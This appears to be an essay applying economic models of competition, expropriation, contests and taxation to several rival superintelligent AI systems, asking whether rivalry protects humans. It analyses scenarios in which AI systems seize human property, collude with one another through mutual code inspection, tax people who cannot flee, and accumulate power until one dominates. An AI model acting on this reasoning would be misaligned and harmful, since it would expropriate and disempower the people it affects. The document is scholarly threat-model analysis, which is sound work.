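# Market analogies for rival AI systems when property rights are not enforced

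## What the market analogy needs from a state

Researchers often classify long-run AI futures by how many great powers they contain. In a unipolar future, one AI system, or one group of systems acting as a unit, is much stronger than everyone else. In a multipolar future, several systems of similar strength coexist and have different goals. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* suggests that multipolar futures tend to be safer for humanity.

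Much of the appeal of that view comes from markets. A town's only baker can charge a lot for bad bread. Five bakers competing for the same customers will bring the price down, even if none of them is kind. By analogy, several powerful AI systems that don't particularly care about people would still have to treat them well, because people who fared badly with one system would turn to another. Humans are the third party in this analogy, between the rivals but not one of them.

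Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies competition between firms, explains when rivalry helps buyers and by how much. Its standard models assume that whoever wants a good has to pay its owner, so they take property rights as given. A property right is a claim to hold and use something, which others respect willingly or under compulsion. In practice it is often an entry in a register, backed by a state that can detect violations, has the force to act on them, and chooses to act. AI systems stronger than any state might face no such enforcer. Each could then compare the price of what people own with the resources needed to expropriate it, which means taking it without consent or payment.

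### Brin's case for rivalry

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, has argued for many years that rivalry is the only workable protection against powerful AI. Brin calls this mechanism reciprocal accountability. He argues that every mind has delusions it cannot cure by itself, but that rivals quickly notice them. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes an early version of the argument, in which the most reassuring sight for ordinary humans would be "a great diversity of mega minds" contending "politely, and under civil rules".

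Brin himself draws the link to markets. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, he credits Adam Smith with the idea that fair competition lets people hold cheaters to account, including those who would use "vast brains" to oppress others. He lists science, markets, democracy, courts and sports as the arenas where such competition has worked. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes offering AI systems electricity and memory in return for taking on separate identities, then setting them against each other on our behalf, much as people already do with lawyers.

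The historical record gives the market analogy some support, since societies that ran on open competition have been unusually good at finding errors and creating wealth. But that competition was regulated. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "flat-fair-open-regulated" and says that "some entity has to create the regulations", without which competitive systems quickly fail. The same post imagines AI systems setting up "just barely enough overmind to supervise and regulate" their own rivalry. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) describes Brin's call for mandatory digital licences for every AI agent, which would need an authority that can refuse a licence and enforce the refusal. Brin is therefore arguing for regulated rivalry, but he leaves open who could regulate the strongest parties.

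As early as 2009, critics of Brin made the related point that minds that compete politely under civil rules already refrain from using force on each other. Somebody would have to build in that restraint, which is a large part of what the rivalry was supposed to provide. In a reply to Brin that Foresight Institute also quotes, Michael Anissimov added that many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join a society, since humans evolved their readiness to care over millions of years of group life. Foresight answers that AI systems need not feel gratitude, because the advantages of belonging to civilization are so great that they "will have no other rational choice". This is a better argument than the appeal to politeness because it depends on costs and benefits, which may or may not favor joining.

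### Why more sellers mean lower prices

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the standard example in 1838. In Cournot competition, firms simultaneously choose how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level that clears the market. Suppose the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity, and production costs nothing.

Suppose one seller makes q units while its rivals together make R. Its revenue is q(100 − q − R), which is highest at q = (100 − R)/2. If n sellers all follow this rule, each makes 100/(n + 1) units, and the price is also 100/(n + 1).

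| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Profit per seller | Buyers' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 278 | 3,472 |

Buyers' gain, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay, nearly triples when the number of sellers rises from one to five. Each extra unit on the market lowers the price of every unit. A monopolist bears that whole loss, so it limits its output. When there are five sellers, each bears only its own share of the loss and its rivals bear the rest, so each produces more than would maximize the sellers' combined profit.

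The analogy applies a result about markets to AI systems: rivals with purely selfish aims end up serving a third party, who gets better terms with each new rival.

### What the state supplies

The quantity a seller chooses to make already depends on protection from theft. If each unit in the example instead cost 20 to make, two secure sellers would charge 46.7 and a secure monopolist would charge 60. If thieves then took half of what the two sellers made and used it themselves, a seller would have to make two units to sell one. Each unit sold would cost 40, and the price with two sellers would rise to 60. That is the secure monopolist's price, so buyers would lose the whole benefit of having a second seller.

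That case is mild because the thieves are outsiders and the sellers still sell. If the sellers can rob the buyers, the demand curve loses its meaning, because P = 100 − Q gives the price people will pay when they are free to keep their money. A seller who can empty a customer's account does not need to produce anything, so q = (100 − R)/2 no longer describes its best move.

Contracts matter because in most trade one side has to pay or deliver before the other. Without enforcement, a seller who has been paid can keep the goods. A buyer who expects this offers nothing, however many sellers are bidding, because more competition lowers the price sellers promise without making them more likely to deliver. In Cournot's model, every unit made reaches a buyer and every buyer pays, so this problem doesn't arise. Reputation can partly replace enforcement if the buyer can tell what was delivered and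 the seller expects to need buyers again.

Humans dealing with much more capable systems may not meet the first of those provisos. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two parties who jointly build a new AI that both can trust. Two AI systems might manage this, but on this view a human party probably couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat.

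A state protects the remaining assumption, that each seller decides alone, by acting against cartels. A cartel is an agreement between rivals to stop competing and share the gains. Two Cournot sellers who agree to make 25 units each can hold the price at 50 and earn 1,250 apiece, against 1,111 if they compete. But each has a reason to cheat, because a seller who makes 37.5 units while the other keeps to 25 earns 1,406. The deal therefore fails if the two meet only once.

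If the sellers meet repeatedly, the deal can become a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because it would lose more by breaking it. If a breach ends cooperation for good, cheating gains 156 once and loses 139 in every later period. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received next period. Two sellers can sustain the cartel at any discount factor above about 0.53, and five sellers need about 0.64. Neither requires much patience. Buyers therefore need an authority to break up the cartel, since its members can maintain it without a court.

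AI systems might find collusion easier than firms do. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) reports that Yudkowsky expects such systems to reach agreements that minimize conflict and give each at least as much as it could have won by competing or fighting. In the ideal case, they read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared set of goals. In the Cournot example, two sellers who did this would act as one, and the price would return to 50. Such a deal would also guarantee nothing to a third party too weak to gain anything through conflict, since each party's share only has to match what it could get that way.

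It is far from certain that AI systems could verify each other this well. Brin raises a similar difficulty, writing that AI systems will easily understand how to split into independent units but may have trouble keeping those units separate enough to "truly and sincerely compete".

### When buying is cheaper than taking

Consider an AI system that wants something a person owns, such as a plot of land with a good power connection. The land is worth V to the system. If it buys, it ends up with V minus the price. If it tries to take the land, it succeeds with probability p, spends c on force whether or not it succeeds, and expects to lose L through penalties or retaliation. Taking is therefore worth pV − c − L. Buying is at least as good when

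price ≤ (1 − p)V + c + L.

If V is 100, the price is 60, p is 0.9 and c is 10, an expected penalty of 50 makes the right-hand side 10 + 10 + 50 = 70. The price is below that ceiling, so the system buys the land, gaining 40 rather than the 30 it would gain by force. With no penalty, the ceiling drops to 20, and the system takes the land because it gains 80 by force and would still gain 40 by buying.

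Locks, walls and guards also raise the ceiling, by lowering p or raising c, but they help less against a stronger buyer. Against an overwhelmingly strong buyer, p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, so the owner can charge no more than L, what the buyer would lose afterwards by stealing.

The ceiling matters even when nobody uses force. Suppose the owner values the land at 50. With secure property, the two sides would settle on a price between 50 and 100. If L is zero and the buyer will attack if refused, an owner who refuses has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the land, which gives refusal an expected value of 5. The owner will therefore accept any price above 5, and the buyer will pay at most 20. The sale looks voluntary, and both sides prefer it to a fight, so an observer who counted only thefts would conclude that property was safe, even though the owner gave up land worth 50 for at most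 20.

So a lot depends on where L comes from. For ordinary firms today, it comes mostly from the state. Defenders of the market analogy sometimes argue that a soap manufacturer that turned to armed conquest would fail, because competitors would keep making better soap and the police and army would stop the attempt. Only the police and army contribute to L here, since better soap can't stop a manufacturer that no longer cares about selling soap.

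L can be positive without a state if the victim is worth keeping as a trading partner. Suppose that the landowner also supplies the AI system with something worth a net 5 in every future period, and that any attempt at theft ends the supply. At a discount factor of 0.9, this stream of future supplies is worth 45 today, so the ceiling rises from 20 to 65 and the system pays the 60. At 0.8, the stream is worth only 20, so the ceiling is 40 and the system steals instead of paying. Foresight's claim about the advantages of civilization amounts to saying that this stream is large. It may well be large for trade between AI systems. For trade with humans, its size depends on how long humans keep supplying something the systems cannot make more cheaply themselves.

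Rival systems could supply the penalty, and there are arguments that rivalry restrains theft even with no authority above the rivals. But a rival can also lower the ceiling. If it will seize half of whatever the first system acquires, by purchase or by force, the land is worth only 50 to the first system, and the ceiling with no penalty falls from 20 to 15. The effect of rivalry depends on whether the rival punishes theft from humans in particular.

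If Anyone Builds It gives a reason to doubt that it would. A person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief or become more reluctant to do business with him. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property scrupulously while taking from humans, without inconsistency or damage to their reputations. In the notation above, L would be high for theft from another AI and close to zero for theft from a person. The supplement adds a thought experiment about a city whose laws assign most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions, an arrangement nobody would expect to last.

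The comparison with animals is weaker than it seems, because many people who no longer work and could not defend their property, such as pensioners, still keep it. The police protect pensioners partly because voters and police officers expect to grow old themselves and have parents they care about. Weak owners can therefore be safe when enforcers have their own reasons to protect them. AI enforcers would have neither of these reasons, so they would need others. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* and *AI Rights for Human Safety* both propose giving AI systems their own property, in the hope that they would then have a stake in the same body of law that protects human owners.

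### Customer, taxed producer, holder of the prize

In the market analogy, humans are customers, but a third party can have other relationships with powerful rivals. A useful test of the relationship is what a rival would lose if the third party disappeared.

A customer has something to offer and can withhold it. If the customer disappears, the seller loses that sale and all later ones. Provided that the protections behind the Cournot result are in place, it applies to customers, and they benefit from a second or fifth seller.

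A taxed producer does not choose whether to pay. For example, a warlord takes part of the crop that farmers grow. If the farmers disappeared, the warlord would lose the next harvest, so even a ruthless one has a reason to leave them enough to live on and plant again. A second warlord nearby might help the farmers if they can move to whichever takes less, but it might harm them if both collect from the same field.

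Another party, the holder of the prize, only possesses what the rivals are fighting over, such as land, energy, minerals or computer hardware. These are just as useful to a rival once the holder is gone. The rivals are in a contest, where each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning or its share of the prize, and nothing requires them to bid for the holder's goodwill. More rivals may mean more fighting on the holder's land. Wild animals have mostly been in this position with people, who often wanted their habitat but seldom their labour.

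The same population can occupy all of these positions at once. One AI system might sell services to a town, another might tax the town's output, and a third might want its land for a power plant. Positions also change over time. If machines come to do all the work that people do, humans will have less to offer as customers and less output to tax, while their land and energy will stay as valuable as before.

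## Two models of an economy where the strong take

Economists have two main ways of modelling an economy without enforced property rights. In one, using force takes no resources and everyone knows who would win, so the weak hand things over without a fight. In the other, rivals use up substantial resources fighting over things they could have shared. Adding rivals doesn't help the third party in the first kind of model and usually harms it in the second. In one notable exception, a strong predator ends up protecting the weak from other predators.

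### Taking in order of strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) gives the standard model of an economy where using force uses up no resources. It starts from the textbook exchange economy, where people arrive with possessions and trade them, and replaces those initial possessions with a ranking by strength. Everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds. The total stock of goods is fixed. Each agent can consume only a limited amount, because otherwise the strongest would take everything.

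A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent can do better by taking goods from a weaker agent or goods that nobody holds. One always exists, and the proof shows how to find it. The strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle from the whole stock, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. No agent then wants anything a weaker agent holds, because it could have chosen those goods itself.

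Suppose there are 100 units of a single good, say energy, and three agents. The strongest wants 50 units and no more, the second wants 30, and the weakest wants as much as it can get. The strongest takes 50, the second takes 30, and the weakest gets 20. If the strongest wants 70 instead, the second takes the remaining 30 and the weakest gets nothing. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, describe the general case as a pie. Agents take as much as they want in order of strength until one can get only part of what it wants, and every weaker agent gets nothing.

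Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's usual sense, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This holds in general because any rearrangement that leaves no one worse off must leave every agent's bundle unchanged. The strongest agent already has its one favourite bundle, so it must keep that bundle. The second agent has its favourite among everything that remained, so it must keep its bundle too, and so on down the ranking. The argument holds only if each agent has a single best choice. If the strongest is indifferent between two houses, it may take the one the second agent strongly prefers, and a swap would then help the second without hurting anyone.

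Efficiency is the property economists most often cite in favor of competitive markets. The jungle is efficient too, so efficiency alone is a weak recommendation. It also does not distinguish between an outcome in which the weakest agent gets 20 and one in which it gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate the parallel with a market in which a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants own gold and want only houses. The richest merchant gets its favourite house, the next richest gets its favourite of the rest, and so on. Ranking the merchants by strength in the same order would produce the same allocation.

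The number of stronger agents affects the weakest party only by changing the total they want. Out of 100 units, one strong agent that wants 80 leaves 20, and so do two that want 50 and 30. If another strong agent arrived wanting 20, nothing would be left. Adding a strong agent does not benefit the weakest party the way a second baker benefits customers by lowering prices.

A lot therefore depends on whether appetites have limits. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the assumption that they do by pointing to physical limits on what people can consume. They see the desire for ever more wealth as a desire for status or influence, which they leave out of the model. AI systems have no such physical limits. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) applies the jungle model to an AI stronger than every human. The AI takes everything if one more unit of resources would still be useful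 to it once it held them all. Otherwise, it leaves some. Even a modest goal might produce a large appetite. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gans notes that a system told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely sure of its count, and might keep using resources to check it.

Gans also considers where the AI's strength would come from. In this version, the AI starts out weak and has to spend resources to become stronger. Each increase in strength lets it expropriate slightly stronger people, and it continues as long as the next person's holdings are worth more than the resources needed for the extra strength. If that is true all the way up the ranking, the AI ends up with everything.

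But Gans then argues that such an AI might hold back from accumulating power. Suppose it can gain power only by creating a separate system that specializes in accumulating it. That system would be stronger than its creator and have different aims, so it could rob its creator too. An AI that foresaw this would not switch the specialist on, and would have to trade for resources. The argument fails if the AI can improve itself directly while keeping its goals, and Gans leaves open whether it could. The argument also considers only one AI at a time. Among several rivals, an AI that declined to build up its power might lose everything to one that took the risk.

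### What the jungle leaves out

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their model is crude. It assumes that using force costs nothing, that agents cannot form coalitions, and that goods exist without being produced, and it does not explain why some agents are stronger than others. They reply that the textbook market is just as crude, since it ignores the cost of enforcing property and does not explain who owned what at the start.

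The most serious omission for a third party is probably the incentive to produce. A farmer who will lose any harvest above 20 units has no reason to grow more than 20. In closing remarks under his own name, Rubinstein answers that the jungle rewards people for becoming strong, which is useful to a society that has to defend itself. This is reasonable for soldiers, but such a reward does not help people who could never become strong enough to matter.

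The paper adds production in an extension. Agents claim shares of whatever the economy can produce, and a strong agent can reorganize production to suit itself, including other people's labour. Under suitable assumptions there is still one equilibrium, and it is efficient. But Piccione warns that it may not be efficient if strong agents choose the methods of production themselves. An agent that can satisfy its appetite in several ways has no reason to choose the way that leaves most for others. For example, an AI system that needs a certain amount of electricity might not care whether it covers a desert or a wheat-growing region with solar panels. The paper leaves coalitions to later work, saying only that their stability is a subtle matter.

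The equilibrium can also disappear if agents care about what others hold. Richter and Rubinstein place three agents in three houses around a circle. The strongest wants to live immediately clockwise of the second, and the second wants to live immediately clockwise of the strongest. Whatever the arrangement, the weakest agent occupies a house that one of the others wants, so it keeps being forced to swap. Rivals for power probably care what others hold, because strength is relative, which makes the basic model's stable outcome less likely among them.

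Another drawback of the jungle is that the weak cannot pay the strong to leave goods for them. In the 100-unit example, the strongest agent's fiftieth unit is worth almost nothing to it, because its appetite is nearly satisfied. That unit may be worth a great deal to the weakest, who has only 20. In a market the weakest would buy it and both would gain, but in the jungle nothing would stop the strongest from keeping both the unit and the payment. *The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) shows that the jungle outcome is efficient if everyone's money holdings stay fixed, but that only the market maximizes the total value of everyone's goods.

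They also let people choose occupations before a random draw determines who is strong. The market then does better in total if it offers every occupation the jungle does and no individual can influence prices. If everyone is identical, everyone does at least as well in the market as in a jungle where all choose alike. These results favor enforcement, but they reveal little about what happens to a particular group without it. People facing much stronger AI systems would not be identical to them, and would know their place in the ranking before the draw.

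Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, studied a stronger agent that first seizes goods from a weaker one and then bargains with it under secure property rights. In their example, the weaker agent starts with all 4 units of each of two goods, and the stronger agent can seize only some bundles.

If the weaker agent will set the terms of trade, the stronger one seizes the bundle it likes best (2 units of the first good and about 2.7 of the second). After trading, the weaker agent has about 1.7 units of each. If the stronger agent will set the terms, it seizes 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. It likes this bundle less, but the weaker agent is left with 3 units of the first good and none of the second, and badly needs to trade. After trading, the weaker agent has only 0.75 units of each.

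The threat of force does more damage when the stronger party is also the better negotiator, even though the final exchange is voluntary and benefits both sides. An AI system might well have both advantages over people. It could then gain more by seizing what people most need and trading it back to them than by seizing what it wants for itself.

### How a predator can become an enforcer

The weakest agent gains nothing from a second strong one in any of these versions. Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024), in *The Emergence of Enforcement*, found conditions under which it does gain. Their model differs mainly in that agents must give something up to steal and can cooperate to produce more.

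Two agents start with 100 units each. If both cooperate, each ends up with 110. The stronger agent can instead arm itself and rob the weaker one, at a cost that rises faster than the amount stolen. Under the paper's cost function, the best theft is 80 units and costs 60. (The paper's worked example puts the cost at 40, but the conclusions are the same.) The stronger agent would then have 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, more than the 110 it would get by cooperating, so it robs the weaker agent and leaves it with 20.

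If there is a third agent stronger than both, it also steals 80 in total, but takes 40 from each of the others. The middle agent could still rob the weakest, but Anderlini and colleagues assume that an agent is easier to rob when it has stolen from others. If the middle agent stole 80, the strongest would respond by taking 120 from it and nothing from the weakest, leaving the middle agent with 100 + 80 − 60 − 120 = 0. If the middle agent cooperates instead, it keeps 110 − 40 = 70. It therefore leaves the weakest agent alone, and the weakest also keeps 70, compared with 20 when there was only one predator.

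The top predator deters theft because thieves are its most profitable targets, not because it wants to protect anyone. This supports the idea that powerful agents might police one another, especially since the result doesn't require courts, reputation or repeated dealings. It also offers an answer to the worry that rivals would punish only thefts from each other, because in this model the top predator punishes thieves whoever their victim was, even the weakest agent.

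But the result comes from a hierarchy with one agent above all the rest. Anderlini and colleagues expect that a group of top predators could provide the same protection under suitable conditions, but only by coordinating. This differs from Brin's picture of rivals who keep each other honest by competing. The enforcer also takes a lot in return for protection, 40 from each agent, although this amount falls as the number of agents grows.

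A large number of agents creates another difficulty. Suppose the top predator stands above thirteen pairs, each with a potential robber and a victim. If each robber steals 80 from its victim, the top predator takes 120 in total, or about 9 from each robber. Each robber is left with about 111, slightly more than the 110 it could have by cooperating and escaping the top predator's attention, so universal robbery is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, only the top predator steals, and each victim loses about 3 instead of 80. Which one occurs depends on what the robbers expect each other to do.

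The assumption that loot makes its holder easier to rob is also important, and it is most plausible for goods that keep well and are easy to move. Anderlini and colleagues connect it with historical research which found that complex states grew up around grain rather than roots and tubers, which are harder to store and carry off. The assumption is less plausible when thieves can turn what they steal into defences. Anderlini and colleagues recognize this effect but leave it out because they want to explain how societies reach the point where elaborate defences are possible. An AI system that stole computer hardware might immediately use it to protect itself, and would then be harder to rob.

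### What fighting costs

Evenly matched rivals don't know who would win, so they may have to fight or at least arm themselves. Three well-known articles model how agents divide their resources between making things and fighting over them: Stergios Skaperdas's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), and Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995).

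The simplest case is a contest between n equal rivals for a prize worth V. Suppose one rival spends x on fighting while the others together spend R, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Its expected gain is

Vx/(x + R) − x.

It should keep spending until the last unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when VR/(x + R)² = 1. If all the rivals spend the same amount, R is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives x = V(n − 1)/n², so the total spending of all n rivals is

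V(n − 1)/n.

Let the prize be worth 100, and suppose that each unit of fighting destroys half a unit of bystanders' wealth.

| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain of each | Bystanders' loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Cartel of 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Cartel of 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Going from two rivals to five raises the bystanders' loss from 25 to 40. As in the Cournot example, each rival ignores the losses its effort imposes on the others, but here the extra effort goes into fighting instead of production.

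A cartel between the rivals would spare bystanders the fighting, but it would not help the prize's original owner. A third party whose land is the prize loses it whether the rivals fight over it or divide it peacefully.

A cartel is also hard to maintain. If nobody else is armed, a tiny amount of spending wins the whole prize, so the agreement fails if the rivals meet only once. Suppose instead that a new prize appears in every period, and that one attack ends the peace for good. An attacker gains V(n − 1)/n once and loses V(n − 1)/n² in every later period. The peace is then self-enforcing if the discount factor is at least n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two rivals and 0.83 for five. On these assumptions, keeping the peace takes more patience than the Cournot sellers needed to fix prices, and additional rivals make both harder. More rivals therefore hurt the bystanders by making fighting both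 more likely and more destructive.

### When armed peace lasts

The waste is smaller when spending has less effect on who wins. Hirshleifer represented this effect with a decisiveness parameter, m. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power m, so the contest above has m = 1. In a war where m is low, even a large advantage gains little ground, while a small lead wins nearly everything when m is high. The same steps as before give total spending of mV(n − 1)/n.

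At m = 0.5, two rivals spend a total of 25 and bystanders lose 12.5, while five rivals spend a total of 40 and bystanders lose 20. At m = 1.25, five rivals would spend the entire prize of 100. Above that value, the formula no longer applies to them because they would do better to stay out. It is hard to say how decisive a conflict between AI systems would be. m would probably be high if a cyberattack could disable a rival before it responded, and lower if rivals had well-separated backups.

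Hirshleifer concluded that armed rivals could coexist indefinitely without anyone above them if decisiveness was low enough and each side's income stayed above what it needed to survive. Suppose two rivals hold 60 and 40 units, each puts the same fraction into fighting, and they then divide the total in proportion to their spending raised to the power m, which measures decisiveness. The lead shrinks each round if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1. At m = 0.5, the holdings become 55 and 45, then about 53 and 47. At m = 2, they become 69 and 31, then 84 and 16, then 96 and 4.

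When force is decisive, rivals waste the most on fighting and are least likely to remain rivals. A third party that hopes to rely on several AI powers balancing each other may therefore bear the losses from a wasteful struggle and still face a single winner.

Grossman and Kim distinguished weapons from fortifications, and found that peace can last if defence takes few enough resources. In a simplified version, an owner with 100 units builds fortifications H, and a rival then chooses how many weapons G to buy. The rival captures a share θG/(H + θG) of the owner's 100 units, where θ measures how well weapons work against fortifications. The first unit of weapons brings in 100θ/H, so attacking is unprofitable once H reaches 100θ. If θ is 0.2, the owner can deter every attack by spending 20 units on fortifications and keep the other 80.

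If θ is above 0.5, complete deterrence uses up more of the owner's resources than it saves. At θ = 1, the owner does best to build only 25 units of fortifications. The rival then spends 25 on weapons and captures 50, so each side ends with a net 25 from property worth 100. If defence took few resources, AI powers could be safe from each other, but people would be protected only if they had their own fortifications that worked against AI attackers.

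Skaperdas showed that two agents may choose not to arm at all, even if they meet only once. In his model they produce something together, and their arms determine how they divide it. Suppose they can produce 100 and split it equally. If one of them moves a unit of effort from production to arms, output falls by 1 and that agent loses 0.5. Arming is not worthwhile if it raises the agent's share by less than about half a percentage point. This peace is possible only if a few weapons give little advantage over someone who has none, whereas in the contest in the table they give a large one.

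He also found that, other things being equal, the less productive agent tends to have more power, since it gives up less output by arming. This is a problem for the hope that AI systems would treat people well because people were useful, since usefulness may keep producers alive without giving them a larger share.

### Whether one predator is better than several

If rivalry between predators is wasteful, the third party might be better off with only one. The economist James Buchanan made this argument about crime in a 1973 essay, *A Defense of Organized Crime?* Monopolists restrict output, which harms the public when they sell bread but helps it when they supply something people want less of. Buchanan therefore thought monopoly preferable in the supply of "bads", and saw some advantage in crime being organized.

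The Cournot equation helps show when he is right. Let Q be the number of burglaries in a city, and let each yield loot worth 100 − Q, because householders keep fewer valuables at home as burglary becomes more common. A single gang commits 50 burglaries, and five competing gangs commit about 83. But the single gang takes more loot in total, 2,500 compared with about 1,390, because competing gangs reduce each other's takings. The victims are therefore better off with five gangs unless each burglary also does more than about 33 units of damage, such as broken doors or injuries. The cost of precautions would lower that figure somewhat.

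Buchanan's argument is therefore strongest when most of the harm comes from the activity itself, as it does when rivals fight. It is weaker for extortion, where much of the harm is the payment. In El Salvador, extortion payments rose after rival gangs agreed to stop fighting. A monopolist may also need violence to keep newcomers out, and it has more money to bribe police and politicians. Buchanan was writing about criminals under a functioning state, whereas no police could restrain a single AI power above every state if it decided to take more.

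Protection is a harder case than burglary because people want it. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006; final version 2012) compares protection by self-governing groups with protection by rulers who work for profit, such as kings and mafia bosses. Protecting many people together takes fewer resources than having each of them guard their own property. Self-government is best for the population because it keeps those savings, but it has trouble surviving. More typically, several lords compete, and the competition uses up all the savings. The population can end up as badly off as it would be without any state, or worse. Konrad and Skaperdas call this a "tragedy of coercion" and offer it as an explanation of why autocracy has been so common.

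The contest formula gives a rough idea of how this happens. Suppose collective protection saves 100 units and lords fight over who gets to collect them. Two lords would use up 50 units between them in the fight, and ten would use up 90, while the farmers would receive nothing in either case. The market analogy breaks down because the soldiers who provide the service can also seize the payment, and no court has authority over the lords.

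Farmers would not necessarily be better off under a single ruler. A sole ruler avoids the cost of fighting other lords but can keep the savings, and once it has a monopoly of force, it has little reason to keep the promises it made while gaining one. Self-government is usually weak, but the Swiss cantons governed themselves for centuries among much larger monarchies.

A more general objection is that if farmers can move, lords may compete by demanding less as well as by fighting. A second lord could then help the farmers, even though both lords are prepared to use force.

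## Rival superintelligences taxing people who can leave

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the most direct argument that people who can leave gain from having several predators. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. He argues that it would often leave people part of what they produce, because people who lose everything stop producing or go elsewhere. On his account, it takes everything only if people cannot punish it, they cannot leave, and it cares little about the future.

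An early version of the paper appeared in November 2025. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed it as a start on a literature that hardly existed, but warned against treating any single paper as the final word. Few direct replies have followed, though several writers have criticized ideas that the paper's argument depends on.

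Thompson's example is a system that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He considers four settings, and people have less power in each than in the one before.

### While people can still punish theft

In the mildest setting, the AI system either buys the zinc or steals it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Punishment means taking back the zinc and imposing a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on electricity or the loss of internet access. The system prefers unpunished theft to buying, and buying to punished theft.

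The system therefore has to predict whether people would really punish it for stealing. They will if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. Suppose they would lose 30 by punishing it. They would punish a theft that took 50 from them, so the system buys instead. They would overlook a theft that took 10, so the system steals.

Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, which societies tolerate to some extent because stopping all of it would cost too much. But a system that understood the rule could repeatedly steal 10 at a time. People would have a reason to respond only if they punished the thefts as a series.

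### When people can flee to a rival

Suppose the system is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong systems control the areas around it. Each can take whatever it likes from the people in its own area and nothing from the other systems. In each period, the local system can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, people move their productive capacity to a rival's area and never come back.

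Let S be what the system gets in a period when it steals everything, and T what it gets in a period when it skims. Let s be what it gets in each later period by stealing from whatever remains after people flee. Thompson assumes that S > T > s and that trade yields less than s, so the system never buys.

If d is the discount factor, skimming forever is worth T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later period, or S + ds/(1 − d). The system holds back if

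T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the system needs a discount factor of at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Stealing would gain it an extra 60 once but lose it 30 in every later period. If fewer people can leave, so that s is 30, it would lose only 10 per period, and the required discount factor would rise to 60/70, or about 0.86.

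Thompson calls the outcome a "market for theft", in which systems compete by offering to take less. People in it are much worse off than customers. They give up 40 in every period for nothing in return, and stay only because moving would be worse.

### When there is nowhere to go

People can't escape heavy taxes by leaving if they are unable to move, if one system is much stronger than its rivals, or if the systems collude. Thompson argues that even a single dominant system would usually not take everything, for the same reason the economist Mancur Olson gave for a stationary bandit, which taxes regularly because it expects to collect again. People who have lost all their zinc have little reason to mine more. Here, s is what the system can steal from people who stay but produce less.

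Such a system might even gain by limiting itself. Say it takes 40 of the 100 units that people produce. If it promised never to take more than 30 percent, people might invest more and produce 150 units, so its share would be 45. Thompson mentions fixed tax schedules and fair procedures as ways to make such a promise. But nobody can hold a dominant system to its word, and the extra output makes breaking the promise more tempting. With S = 150, T = 45 and s = 10, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.75, up from 0.67.

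Everything here depends on patience. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. That argument seems incomplete, since patience also depends on what a system could do with the resources today. If it can invest a unit of zinc and have two units next period, then a unit next period is worth only half a unit now. Its discount factor is 0.5, so with the original numbers it steals, however long it expects to live. It would also steal at any other return above 50 percent per period. Many people expect superintelligence to bring very fast growth, which would make such returns more likely.

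Some safety researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term preferences, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson thinks this could backfire, because an impatient system would plunder people whom a patient one would tax. His warning applies to systems that are already strong enough to plunder, whereas the proposals are meant to keep systems from becoming that strong.

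### When the system comes only once

In the bleakest setting, the system has one chance to take from people and no later income to protect. People move first, producing either a surplus or only enough to live on. The system will steal any surplus. If there is none, it has almost nothing to steal, but it can pay people in advance to mine zinc. Thompson concludes that people would keep their promise to mine it, because those who took the payment and mined nothing would lose the little they had.

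Let E be the system's payoff from trade and I its payoff from ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. Because the zinc arrives after the payment, trade on credit is worth dE, where d now covers the time between payment and delivery. The system pays in advance if

d ≥ I/E.

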